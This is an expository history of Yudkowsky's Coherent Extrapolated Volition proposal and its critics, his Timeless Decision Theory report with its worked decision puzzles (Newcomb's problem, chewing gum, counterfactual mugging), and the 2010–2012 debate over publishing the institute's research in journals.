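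The 2004 discussion is in one respect better documented than that of 2001. The essay ends with ten questions, and for six of them Yudkowsky gives the asker's name or pseudonym. The SL4 archive preserves more of the argument. In June 2004 a member, Michael Roy Ames, wrote that it was confusing to talk about collective volition *doing* anything. He thought of it as data the AI would use to learn what people want.

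Yudkowsky agreed on 12 June that his wording was confusing, but said Ames's version was wrong. If the AI treats human wishes as an external target, it can meet that target by altering people until they are easy to satisfy. He wanted the AI to regard its own decision-making as an approximation to that of extrapolated humanity. The question should therefore be what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, which is broader than what it would want. People don't have tidy utility functions, and some of their choices, such as whether to look for the best option or settle for a good one, have to come before any such function. The surviving essay still defines CEV as "our wish", but in an answer at the back Yudkowsky corrects himself mid-sentence from what humankind "wants" to what we would decide.

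Ames had asked for clearer wording, and within days of the announcement he got a clearer account of the idea, faster than any journal would have published one. But readers who have only the essay won't find the point about altering people, which is the reason for the distinction.

### Whether wishes converge

The wiki on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the later discussion, lists two main problems with CEV: it would be extremely hard to implement, and human values may not converge.

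Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that the answer to "what does humanity want?" might be "nothing". He hoped for better because many disagreements come from factual mistakes or careless thinking, which the extrapolation is supposed to remove. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, as when Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, add up. But those wishes may not add up, because two people can love all of humanity and disagree completely about what would be good for it, especially if one of them wants to save everyone's soul.

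Yudkowsky's better reply is that CEV doesn't need much convergence. He later explained that the word "coherent" tells the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and doesn't predict that they will. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his fullest later account, written for Arbital, a website of explanations about mathematics and AI, gives two examples. Nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, so it should do that, but people would never agree on pizza toppings, so it should leave that choice alone. An AI that only prevented catastrophes would still be extremely valuable.

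Hibbard pointed out in his December 2005 critique that if there isn't even that much agreement, the AI will stand down and somebody else will build a superintelligence by another method. Yudkowsky's arrangements for failing safely make only his own project safe.

In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel, signing as Ben G, proposed a series of extrapolations, with humanity studying the results of each before going on to the next. Real people could then react to the predictions about them. He offered the scheme mainly for "intellectual stimulation and amusement", and noted that an AI might lose interest in the task once it was smarter than its makers.

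### Whether the answer depends on the procedure

Even if the volitions converge, what they converge on might depend on how the programmers define extrapolation. Teaching Fred more facts and then making him kinder could produce a different Fred than doing it in the opposite order. Yudkowsky granted that several reasonable starting points might lead to different stable results, each the best by its own criterion. He accepted this ("okay. Whatever") as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live.

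He placed some limits on the procedure. It can't define wisdom as whatever you would call wisdom if you were wiser, because that is circular. It must start with your present judgment, add knowledge and thinking time, ask the improved you what wisdom is, and continue from there. The programmers may test a couple of different orders for these steps, but not search every possible order for a result they like.

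This problem gets worse if the volitions fail to converge at first, because Yudkowsky's remedy is to try another definition, and each new try gives the programmers more say over the outcome. A warning on Arbital is that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden.

Small details of the definition can matter. A reader's comment on the same page raises the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a perfect version of you might find your actual life so inferior that it would advise you to die. The reader suggests giving the improved self only the knowledge and skills that you could acquire with enough time. This seems sensible, but a programmer who hadn't read Sobel might not have thought to include it.

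Another difficulty is that predicting what you would decide after fifty more years of growing up may require the AI to build a model of you so detailed that the model is itself a person. Yudkowsky hoped that rougher models would be enough, since predicting a population can be easier than predicting one individual. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something without knowing what any one of them would say. He admitted that ruling out conscious models could bias the results, and said to ask him again in a year.

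### Whose minds count

CEV extrapolates the humans who are alive when it runs. One could also include animals, the dead, or intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe. On animals, Arbital replies that extrapolated humans can choose to protect them if that is right. Even a small minority of humans who cared strongly might be enough to protect them, since hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence was providing for people. Extrapolated animals might want very strange things.

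Yudkowsky saw that these answers would also justify extrapolating only the programmers and trusting their better selves to care about everyone else. His reason for including all living humans is mostly political. Living people can object to the project, whereas animals and the dead can't. "Everyone alive" is also a *Schelling point*, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. He includes babies and uncontacted tribes, who can't object either, because leaving them out would be what he calls being a jerk.

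Another commenter challenged this reasoning. A rich person might want votes in proportion to present influence, a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. None of these options stands out enough to end the argument. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people in a position to fight over the AI. This is a serious objection if equal votes are meant to prevent a fight. Someone replied by pointing to some newly added sections of the page, but added, "I doubt it will satisfy you".

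One of those sections returns to the selfish majority. In 2004 Yudkowsky had imagined 80% of humanity voting to let anyone with a computer create innocent beings and torture them, a rule that would cost the 80% nothing. He called this a real possibility and refused to tinker with CEV to exclude it. The later proposal does tinker:

1. Extrapolate everyone.
2. Extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and let them approve or reject the result.
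3. If they reject it, extrapolate everyone again without those parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others if given the power to. Hold a second vote.
4. If that fails too, shut down.

The Last Judge also had a veto, but this scheme gives the veto to the project's own supporters and changes the electorate if those supporters don't like the first result. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He defends the new step by arguing that people who think it's fine to act without regard for others can't complain when others do the same to them.

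### Hibbard's critique of 2005

Hibbard's most substantial criticism was, again, about politics. Yudkowsky was still telling readers not to fight over who would build the AI. Hibbard replied that this advice makes sense only if the institute builds it first, and he couldn't imagine the institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Defense Department or the Japanese government. If it did, he expected the American government to take over the project. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977, after which the government ordered him to keep it secret. Hibbard was right about the competition. The institute never built an AI, and Google became one of the leading developers.

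He also repeated his 2003 question about what values would guide the AI while it was still learning. Yudkowsky deliberately left out the technical side, so the essay contains no answer.

Hibbard also argued that predicting the consequences of one's values is just what intelligence does, so "extrapolation" shouldn't count as a theory of friendliness. Without it, he thought, CEV looked much like his own proposal to reward an AI for long-term human happiness. But Hibbard's AI predicts what will make people happy, while Yudkowsky's predicts how people would revise their ideas about what they want, and they might decide that other things matter besides happiness.

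Two of Hibbard's objections rest on misreadings. He objected that CEV aims at a "final" state of history, but Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't expect humanity to use CEV forever. Hibbard also found it inconsistent that Yudkowsky mocked AIs trained on smiles and then relied on an AI that could recognise screams. But Yudkowsky used screaming as a figure of speech for people's objections, which the AI would predict from models of their minds.

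Hibbard's last argument used Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements. He inferred that an AI whose goals came with a mathematical proof of stability would probably be less capable than humans. But the theorem doesn't rule out this particular proof, and the step from Gödel to human superiority comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, whose argument most logicians reject. Hibbard made a stronger point when he noted that the institute had published no details of its plan for such a proof.

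### What Yudkowsky now thinks CEV is for

On Arbital, Yudkowsky still describes CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if you can reliably give it a very complicated goal. He doesn't recommend it for the first superintelligence, because the concept is recursive and phrases like "know more" hide value judgments. An AI would probably have to learn to do what its programmers mean before they could explain CEV to it. He would have the first project build a "Task AGI", an AI that carries out limited jobs, and use it to get out of immediate danger. Everyone might agree in advance to try CEV next.

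People can agree on a method in advance while disagreeing about what it will show. Yudkowsky imagines two physicists, one of whom thinks an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10<sup>−28</sup> grams while the other thinks it is a million times smaller. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and splitting the difference would satisfy neither. But both could accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence. The analogy is weaker for ethics, as he admits, because the physicists are asking the same question, while two people whose volitions are extrapolated might not be.

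He added a signed note in 2023 about how to combine the volitions. The page had relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each side has limited influence and can use more of it on the issues it cares about most. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out that in Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen negotiator becomes dictator if the negotiators fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and everyone else would create heaven. The expected value of a random dictator to an ordinary person is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. Ordinary people would therefore do better to hand over the whole future in return for a promise of no hell.

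Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to drop the random dictator. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't attempt it anyway, even with a long time to think.

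## Timeless Decision Theory (2009 to 2010): from forum posts to a report

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* was about what a superintelligent AI should aim at. Yudkowsky also needed a theory of how it should choose between actions once it had an aim, and he thought the standard theories led to bad choices whenever someone else could predict them. By the summer of 2009 he had a replacement, which he called timeless decision theory (TDT). People on LessWrong were mentioning it regularly, but he had not written it up.

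The computer engineer Wei Dai saw "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish Timeless Decision Theory (TDT) soon. In August 2009 Dai combined ideas from the forum with some of his own into an alternative, which he posted as *Towards a New Decision Theory*. One reader complained that people kept mentioning TDT as though it were something real, when the name apparently referred to unpublished material, and asked what everyone other than Yudkowsky thought they were talking about.

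Dai asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't saved people a lot of guessing by explaining earlier that the theory was mainly about *logical uncertainty*, which means not knowing the result of a calculation that has only one possible answer. Yudkowsky replied "All right, fine" on 19 August in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and listed the ideas from which a reader could rebuild the theory. The reader would first need to know two fairly demanding books, or one of them and a doctoral thesis. Yudkowsky thought a proper account would take "a mini-book", and wasn't sure writing it was the best use of his time.

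One reader of the summary called TDT "vaporware", the word for software that a company advertises but never releases. Another, apparently Dai, complained more usefully that he understood the theory well enough to get research ideas from it, but not well enough to look for mistakes. If he tried to rebuild it and got stuck, neither he nor Yudkowsky could tell whether the mistake was his or Yudkowsky's.

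Yudkowsky wrote the mini-book, and the institute published it in 2010. In roughly the first half, he uses two puzzles that favor opposing decision theories to try to make readers dissatisfied with the existing ones.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the more famous puzzle, and Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. In Yudkowsky's version, a superintelligent Predictor offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only box B. The Predictor put the million in box B if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. It has already left, so your choice can't change what is in the boxes. You have watched it play a thousand times, and it has always been right.

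Suppose, a little more cautiously, that it is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The average winnings are:

- Only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The Predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. If its accuracy is *p*, people who take one box average $1,000,000*p*, and people who take both average $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*p*. Taking one box has the higher average whenever *p* is above 50.05%, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

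These calculations follow *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the rule of choosing the act that would give you the best news about how things will turn out. Learning that you had taken only box B would be excellent news.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT), the rule of choosing the act that you expect to cause the best results, leads to the opposite answer. Your choice can't cause a million dollars to appear in box B or to vanish from it. If you think the money is there with probability *q*, taking only box B is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *q* is. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that box B has no back and a friend is looking in from behind. Whether she sees a million dollars or an empty box, you will get $1,000 more if you take both.

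Defenders of CDT know that they would leave this game with less money than their opponents. In 1978, Gibbard and Harper argued that a good enough predictor can choose to reward irrational people, and that this doesn't make them any less irrational.

### The chewing-gum case

Cases of the other kind embarrass EDT. Philosophers usually tell a story about King Solomon, or about a gene that causes both smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky uses chewing gum instead, because smoking really does cause cancer and he didn't want that knowledge to get in the way. In his story, a study finds that people who chew gum are much more likely to die of throat abscesses before they are 50. Then researchers discover a gene, CGTA, that makes people prone to abscesses and also makes them tend to chew gum. They publish these death rates:

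| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

Chewing gum helps you whether or not you have the gene, because the saliva kills the bacteria. Gum-chewers die more often only because most of them have the gene. (Yudkowsky's original study puts the death rate at 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else. No mixture of the rates in the table can produce either figure. The slip is harmless, but a careful referee would have caught it.)

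An EDT agent asks what she would learn from the news that she had chewed gum. Yudkowsky doesn't say how common the gene is, so suppose that half the population chews gum, and that 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers have the gene. Her chance of dying is then:

- Chew: 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8% = about 85%
- Don't chew: 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11% = about 15%

The EDT agent therefore doesn't chew the gum. Her choice can't change whether she has the gene, and she loses the gum's protection against the abscesses. A CDT agent puts his chance of having the gene at 50%, the rate in the whole population, whether or not he chews. He calculates a 48.5% chance of dying if he chews and 55% if he doesn't, so he chews.

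EDT seems to fail here, but it has a defence. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1984 that an agent who notices her craving for gum already has the bad news. She learns nothing more from chewing it, so she may as well chew. Eells then extended the argument to agents who can't observe their own cravings. They make a tentative decision, treat it as evidence, and decide again, possibly many times. He concluded that such an agent would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky wanted a theory on which you chew the gum and take one box, but an agent who reasons as Eells describes chews the gum and takes both boxes, losing the million dollars.

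### The difference Nozick asked for

Nozick favoured taking both boxes, but he asked people who disagreed what difference between Newcomb's problem and cases like the gum would justify ignoring the causal argument in the first and following it in the second. Yudkowsky admired the question and thought later philosophers had often neglected it.

He begins his answer by arguing that, even by the standards of CDT, you should commit to taking only box B if you can do so before the Predictor examines you, because the commitment would cause the Predictor to fill the box. But a CDT agent has no reason to commit in advance to avoiding gum. The two cases therefore have different structures, and one can see this without rejecting CDT.

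He also invented "Newcomb's Soda", a case meant to separate one-boxing from EDT. You drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. Chocolate Soda gives you an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it will later receive a million dollars. Vanilla Soda gives you an unconscious desire for vanilla ice cream, and its drinkers don't receive the million. You then choose an ice cream, and eating vanilla earns you $1,000. In the past, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. EDT therefore values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, the same as one box and two boxes when the Predictor is right 90% of the time. But your choice of ice cream has no influence on which soda you drank, so vanilla looks like the sensible choice.

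Yudkowsky tried both puzzles on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took only box B, and all three chose vanilla, though one first said chocolate. The fourth took both boxes and chose vanilla. Yudkowsky admits that four friends are a small sample, but their answers show that a person can take one box without following EDT. They also count against Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people use a weighted mixture of EDT and causal decision theory. The sums at stake are the same in both puzzles, so a mixture that picks one box should also pick chocolate.

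### Two calculators

Yudkowsky builds his own theory on the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A diagram has a node for each variable and arrows running from causes to their direct effects. In the example Yudkowsky borrows, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects how slippery it is. To get the probability of a whole situation, you multiply the probabilities of each variable's value given its direct causes. A summer day (25%) with no rain (80%), the sprinkler on (30%), and a sidewalk that is wet (99%) and slippery (80%) has a probability of about 4.8%.

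The diagram also captures the difference between seeing and doing. If you see that the sidewalk is wet, you should think it more likely that it has rained. If you wet it yourself with a bucket, you shouldn't. To represent the bucket, you erase the arrows that lead into "wet", set that node by hand, and work out the effects further down. Pearl writes this operation as "do". With it, one can state both of the older theories in a line each:

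- EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest total of U(*x*) × P(*x* | *a*)
- CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest total of U(*x*) × P(*x* | do(*a*))

Here *x* is a possible outcome, U(*x*) is its utility and P is its probability. Both kinds of agent want the same things, so the dispute is entirely about probabilities.

Yudkowsky found a case that ordinary causal diagrams get wrong. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both machines down to the last transistor, but you haven't done the sum. Someone you trust tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a 50% chance. In an ordinary diagram, the two screens can be connected only through something physical, such as the factory that made both machines. Since you already know everything about the machines' physical state, seeing one screen should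 give you no further information about the other. You would then put a 25% chance on Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168, and should be willing to pay up to $25 for a bet that wins $100 in that case. But you know the bet is worthless, because both calculators will show the same answer.

He repairs the diagram by adding a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. You can't observe this node directly, but once you see one screen you can infer the answer, and from the answer what the other screen shows. The node represents your ignorance of a piece of arithmetic, which behaves just like ignorance of a common cause. He isn't claiming that the number exists in a separate realm and physically affects the screens.

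Yudkowsky then treats a decision as another calculation. He imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs as software, so that the Predictor can copy him exactly. The Predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., runs the copy through the game, and fills box B if the copy takes only that box. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. He and the copy are like the two calculators, so the diagram needs a node for the output of Andy's decision process, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's.

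If Andy follows CDT, he sets only his own action at eight o'clock by hand and leaves the copy's action alone. He then imagines a world in which one computation gives two different answers, even though he can know that this is impossible. Yudkowsky adds that such an agent is also inconsistent in how he treats himself and other players. After watching a thousand others play, he can see the connection between their choices and box B and use it to predict how the next player will do, but he switches to a different diagram when his own turn comes.

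In TDT, one sets the node for the computation's output. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has a one-sentence version: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", including everywhere else that the computation is running. In the notation above:

- TDT: choose the act *a* with the highest total of U(*x*) × P(*x* | do(this computation outputs *a*))

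### Boxes, gum and time

In Newcomb's problem, setting the node to "only box B" means the copy takes only box B, the Predictor fills it, and Andy collects $1,000,000. Setting it to "both" gets him $1,000, so he takes only box B. If the Predictor makes an informed guess instead of running an exact copy, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the guess and attaches the Predictor's accuracy to the arrow. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same as under EDT.

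TDT and EDT disagree about whether to chew the gum. The gene might affect which decision process you run, but it can't affect what a given process outputs, just as a factory can determine which sum a calculator performs but not the answer. No arrow therefore runs from the gene to the output node. Setting that node to "don't chew" raises your chance of dying without changing your chance of having the gene, so under TDT you chew.

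Yudkowsky had to work quite hard to make this case coherent. If everybody followed CDT, they would all start chewing gum as soon as they heard about the research, and chewing would stop being evidence of the gene. To preserve the correlation, he imagines a world where people without the gene follow EDT and avoid gum, while the gene makes its carriers decide in a different way and chew it. A carrier who thinks "if only I avoided gum, I probably wouldn't have the gene" is then imagining that she decides one way while everyone who reasons as she does decides the other way, which is the same mistake he finds in CDT. He presents this as one possible mechanism and doesn't work through a more ordinary one, in which the gene gives people a taste for gum.

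Yudkowsky accepts that Andy's choice at eight can't *change* what the Predictor put in the box at seven. But he thinks nobody changes the future either, because there is only one future, and it includes whatever people decide. He prefers to say that a decision *determines* an outcome, whether the outcome comes before or after the decision, and this is what makes the theory "timeless". He discusses a version of the puzzle by the writer Martin Gardner in which box B contains a large number and you win the million if the number is prime. The Predictor chose a prime only if it expected you to leave box A behind. Gardner thought it obvious that you can't make a number prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, but says that you can't alter the output of your own decision process either, and that you just don't know what it is until you have finished deciding.

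This is partly a proposal about how to use words, but he also has a more practical argument about betting. Suppose that box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and that a CDT agent treats its choice as independent of the box's contents. Someone offers the agent a third button, which takes both boxes and also stakes $100 at five to one that box B is full. The agent calculates that the bet will return 0.63 × $500 = $315 on average, so it presses the button. It loses the $100, because box B is empty for people who take both. To avoid this loss, a CDT agent has to predict its own choice before making it, whereas a TDT agent gets the right answer from the diagram.

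### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

In both abstracts of the report, Yudkowsky says that TDT agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. He never works through the case in the body, but it follows easily from the rule. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. In the payoffs that a reader used in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, both players get 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each player gains one point by defecting, whatever the other does, so two CDT agents defect and get 1 each.

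If two TDT agents are running the same computation, setting its output to "cooperate" gives each of them 5 and setting it to "defect" gives each of them 1, so they cooperate. Cooperating can still be better when the match is imperfect. If the other player has a probability *q* of making the same choice, cooperating is worth 5*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 6(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* is above 60%. A TDT agent defects against a player whose choice has no connection with its own.

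The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same conclusion in the 1980s, and called it "superrationality". He argued that players who know they all reason alike should realise that they will all choose alike, and so pick the option that is best when everyone picks it. Yudkowsky describes TDT as a formal version of this idea in the longer of his two abstracts, but his references don't include Hofstadter's essays on it. Gary Drescher, whose 2006 book *Good and Real* defends acting for the sake of results that the act doesn't cause, appears only in a footnote, in a short list of people who have proposed other decision theories. Yudkowsky's main contribution was to fit these ideas into Pearl's diagrams and so show why the same reasoning doesn't lead you to give up gum.

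### Agents who would rather decide differently

The report's boldest claim is that CDT and EDT agents would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that uses CDT, can rewrite its own code, and expects to meet the Predictor tomorrow. It considers adding an exception to its program that would make it take only box B in Newcomb's problem. The Predictor hasn't examined it yet, so the new code will cause the Predictor to fill the box. The AI compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and makes the change. If it doesn't know which puzzles of this kind it will face, it will adopt a general rule that covers them all.

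An EDT agent has a similar reason to change how she decides before a game of Newcomb's Soda. If she commits herself to vanilla before she gets a soda, the commitment is no evidence about which soda she will get, and she earns an extra $1,000. Yudkowsky calls a way of deciding *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent who uses it would prefer a different one.

By itself, this test is too strict. A superintelligence might threaten to kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes alphabetically, without thinking about the consequences. You would want to become an agent who decides alphabetically, but this doesn't show that it is irrational to think about consequences. Yudkowsky therefore limits his claim to *decision-determined* problems, in which the payoff depends only on what sort of decision you make, not on how you reach it or on anything else about you. Newcomb's problem qualifies,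 because the Predictor doesn't care why you leave box A behind. (Nozick's original version doesn't quite qualify, since his Predictor leaves box B empty if it expects you to toss a coin.) Neither the threat to your daughter nor the gum case qualifies, since in the gum case the gene affects your health whatever you decide.

CDT agents do as well as anyone on a narrower class of problems, in which the payoff depends only on acts the agent has already performed. Their defenders could say that only these problems are fair. Yudkowsky answers with a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Your car has broken down in the desert, and the only other driver for miles is a selfish man who is good at reading faces. It will cost him $20 to take you home, and he'll do it if he expects you to pay him $100 afterwards. If you are a selfish CDT agent, you will have no reason to pay once you are home. The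 driver can see this and leaves you there. He only wants his $80 profit and has nothing against rational people. People do read one another's faces, so weak versions of Newcomb's problem are common in ordinary life. This is a good reply, although Yudkowsky concedes that the real cases aren't purely decision-determined, because some people blush more easily than others.

The imitation argument applies only to predictions made after the AI rewrites itself. An AI that rewrites itself on Monday has a causal reason to start taking only one box from Predictors who examine it later, but it would still take both boxes from a Predictor who examined it on Sunday, because the rewrite can't affect that prediction. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky accurately wrote that a CDT agent would turn itself into "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT".

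A defender of CDT can also accept the whole argument and still take both boxes. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who in 1999 described a two-boxer called Rachel. She wishes she were the type of person for whom the Predictor leaves a million dollars, but she isn't, and she thinks it would be silly to turn down $1,000 given the options she has. Yudkowsky says he hasn't shown CDT to be irrational, only that its followers would wish to decide differently, and he lets readers judge how much this matters. People who think a rational agent is one who ends up with the money will find it decisive. Rachel thinks rationality is about choosing well among the available options, which the Predictor set before she arrived.

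Rachel would have more trouble with another of his examples. Suppose that in 10% of games the Predictor waits to see what you take before filling box B, and that it never makes a mistake. A CDT agent who doesn't know when the Predictor moves will take only box B, because a 10% chance of causing it to contain a million dollars is worth far more than an extra $1,000. She always wins the million. Before the game, a friend offers to tell her when the Predictor will move. If she listens, then 90% of the time she will learn that it moves first, take both boxes and get only $1,000. Her average falls to 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900, so she should be willing to pay her friend up to $899,100 to keep quiet. Yudkowsky thought that paying to avoid the truth was a terrible sign in a decision theory, and it is harder to blame this result on a biased Predictor.

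### What would follow from a different output?

An agent using TDT has to ask what would happen if its computation gave one output or another. But a computation has only one output, so all but one of these suppositions are contradictions, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky knew this, and thought it caused nearly all the confusion about Newcomb's problem. He replied that an agent who is still deciding doesn't know which suppositions are impossible. This explains why the agent can ask the question without obvious absurdity, but it doesn't explain how to answer it.

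It is easy to decide how much of an exact copy's behaviour to treat as depending on your output, because exact copies all give the same output. It is harder in most real cases, which involve somebody who reasons a bit like you, or who has thought about you without simulating you. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists several relations of this kind as things that the theory couldn't yet handle. In the 2010 report, Yudkowsky calls his arrow from a computation to a rough prediction of it "somewhat ad-hoc", and he suspects that Pearl's diagrams are the wrong tool for uncertainty about mathematics. He suggests that, for the moment, one should "ask a human mathematician" for the probability that an unknown sum has a particular answer.

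Yudkowsky also says he will delay the formal version of the algorithm, because it needs extra steps that are easier to justify after working through another problem, but the report ends without it. Someone who wanted to program a TDT agent in 2010 would have found a formula in the forum post, with its most important part unspecified, and an informal description in the report. Yudkowsky could fairly say that CDT was no better specified, since its theorists also need to know what would happen if an agent acted differently. He complained that they treated the answers as "mana from heaven".

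In 2009 he had posted a list of problems with TDT that he couldn't solve. One was how TDT agents should deal with each other when each one's choice depends on how the other will respond. A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* made this concrete with the prisoner's dilemma above. You have to enter an AI in a game against a TDT agent. The TDT agents know which program you entered, but each thinks it equally likely that it is facing your AI or another TDT agent. Suppose you enter a CDT agent:

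- If a TDT agent cooperates, it expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5.
- If it defects, so will whoever it is facing, and it gets 1.

If you enter a CDT agent, it defects while its opponent cooperates, and you get 6. If you enter a TDT agent, everybody cooperates and you get 5. So even a TDT agent would choose to enter a CDT agent. If the TDT agent had to play the game itself and could rewrite its own code, it would stop using TDT, which is the same fault Yudkowsky had found in CDT.

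He replied that the example fell outside the class of problems he meant, because the opponents were responding to how your AI decides, not just to what it decides. He also wondered whether TDT agents might defect against anyone who entered a CDT agent, to discourage the trick. Whether they could depends on who "acts first" in a negotiation where neither side moves before the other, and he admitted that his understanding of this was "still shaky". His reply keeps his claim technically true, but an AI dealing with other AIs would often face such cases.

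### Counterfactual mugging and the updateless alternative

*Counterfactual mugging*, another problem case for TDT, involves only one agent and a coin. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and you have to decide whether to pay.

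Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays, since that policy gains you 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. After you lose the toss, you know you won't get the $10,000, and paying just costs you $100. A TDT agent takes what it has observed as given and looks for the best output, so it keeps its money. If it had thought about the game beforehand, it would have rewritten itself to pay.

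The agent that Dai described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* does pay. Dai pictures an AI as a program that receives an input (all its memories and observations) and returns an output (its decision). The world is a larger program that runs the AI's program at various points. For each possible output, the AI asks how the whole world-program would go if it returned that output for that input. On seeing heads, it doesn't delete the branch in which the coin landed tails. In Dai's example, it starts with $100:

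- Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

Because such an agent never revises its probabilities in response to what it sees, people came to call the idea *updateless decision theory* (UDT). Dai showed that the agent can still use evidence, because it can choose a different output for each input. In his example, an AI has to give the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red and five white balls, and the AI scores more for better predictions. The best output for the input "one red ball so far" is 4/9, the same answer that ordinary updating gives.

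UDT doesn't fill the main gap in TDT. Dai simply gave his AI a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate what would follow from each output, and he listed uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem. He also left open how to translate wishes about the physical world into wishes about programs. But UDT handles a case that TDT gets wrong. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that Dai and another LessWrong contributor, Vladimir Nesov, might have solved one of his open problems.

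The 2010 report contains neither counterfactual mugging nor Dai's theory. In it, Yudkowsky defines decision-determined problems as those whose payoff depends only on decisions the agent actually faces at some point. If the coin lands tails, Omega never asks you for the $100, so the definition excludes counterfactual mugging.

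## The dispute over publishing in journals, 2010 to 2012

Yudkowsky argues with philosophers throughout *Timeless Decision Theory*, but the institute published the report itself rather than in a philosophy journal. Between 2010 and 2012, a number of people asked why the institute published its own research. Some wanted specialists to check the work. Others wanted evidence that the staff were competent, and would have accepted a successful product as readily as a paper.

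### What the critics wanted

The argument on LessWrong in 2010 was partly about whether the institute's reports should be called academic papers. One user complained that the institute had no public ties to mainstream institutions with relevant expertise. Another replied with a link to its "academic papers". A third objected that these were technical reports, and that an academic wouldn't call them published papers until a reputable journal had accepted them. This user said acceptance adds "at least a modicum of unbiased review", a letters column for criticism, a promise that somebody will keep the text available, and a place in citation indexes.

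The third user did not object to the contents and called the articles "high-quality". Only the first item on the list is peer review, and a preprint archive could have provided most of the others.

The user who had started the argument also asked why Yudkowsky hadn't done the work of getting academia's attention. Someone answered that he had limited time and more important things to do. This person added that academic research "gets by on volume", which would be dangerous for Friendly AI because a small error could do enormous harm. Although that risk may be a reason to publish less, it's also a reason to have more people check what does get published.

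In a June 2010 blog post, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) accepted that AI carries "enormous risks and upsides" but didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, interviewed several of the institute's staff in February 2011. He wrote in his published notes that he saw few "impressive" achievements, such as patents, publications or commercially viable inventions. The institute's publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of doubtful relevance.

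He didn't think the institute needed any of these things to carry out its mission. But he thought people with rare insight ought to be able to produce something outsiders would recognise as good, and that trying to do so would hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions. The staff told him they were already making a "push to get published in traditional academic journals" for similar reasons. They were warier of patents and products, because knowledge useful for building AI in general could help someone build an unfriendly AI first.

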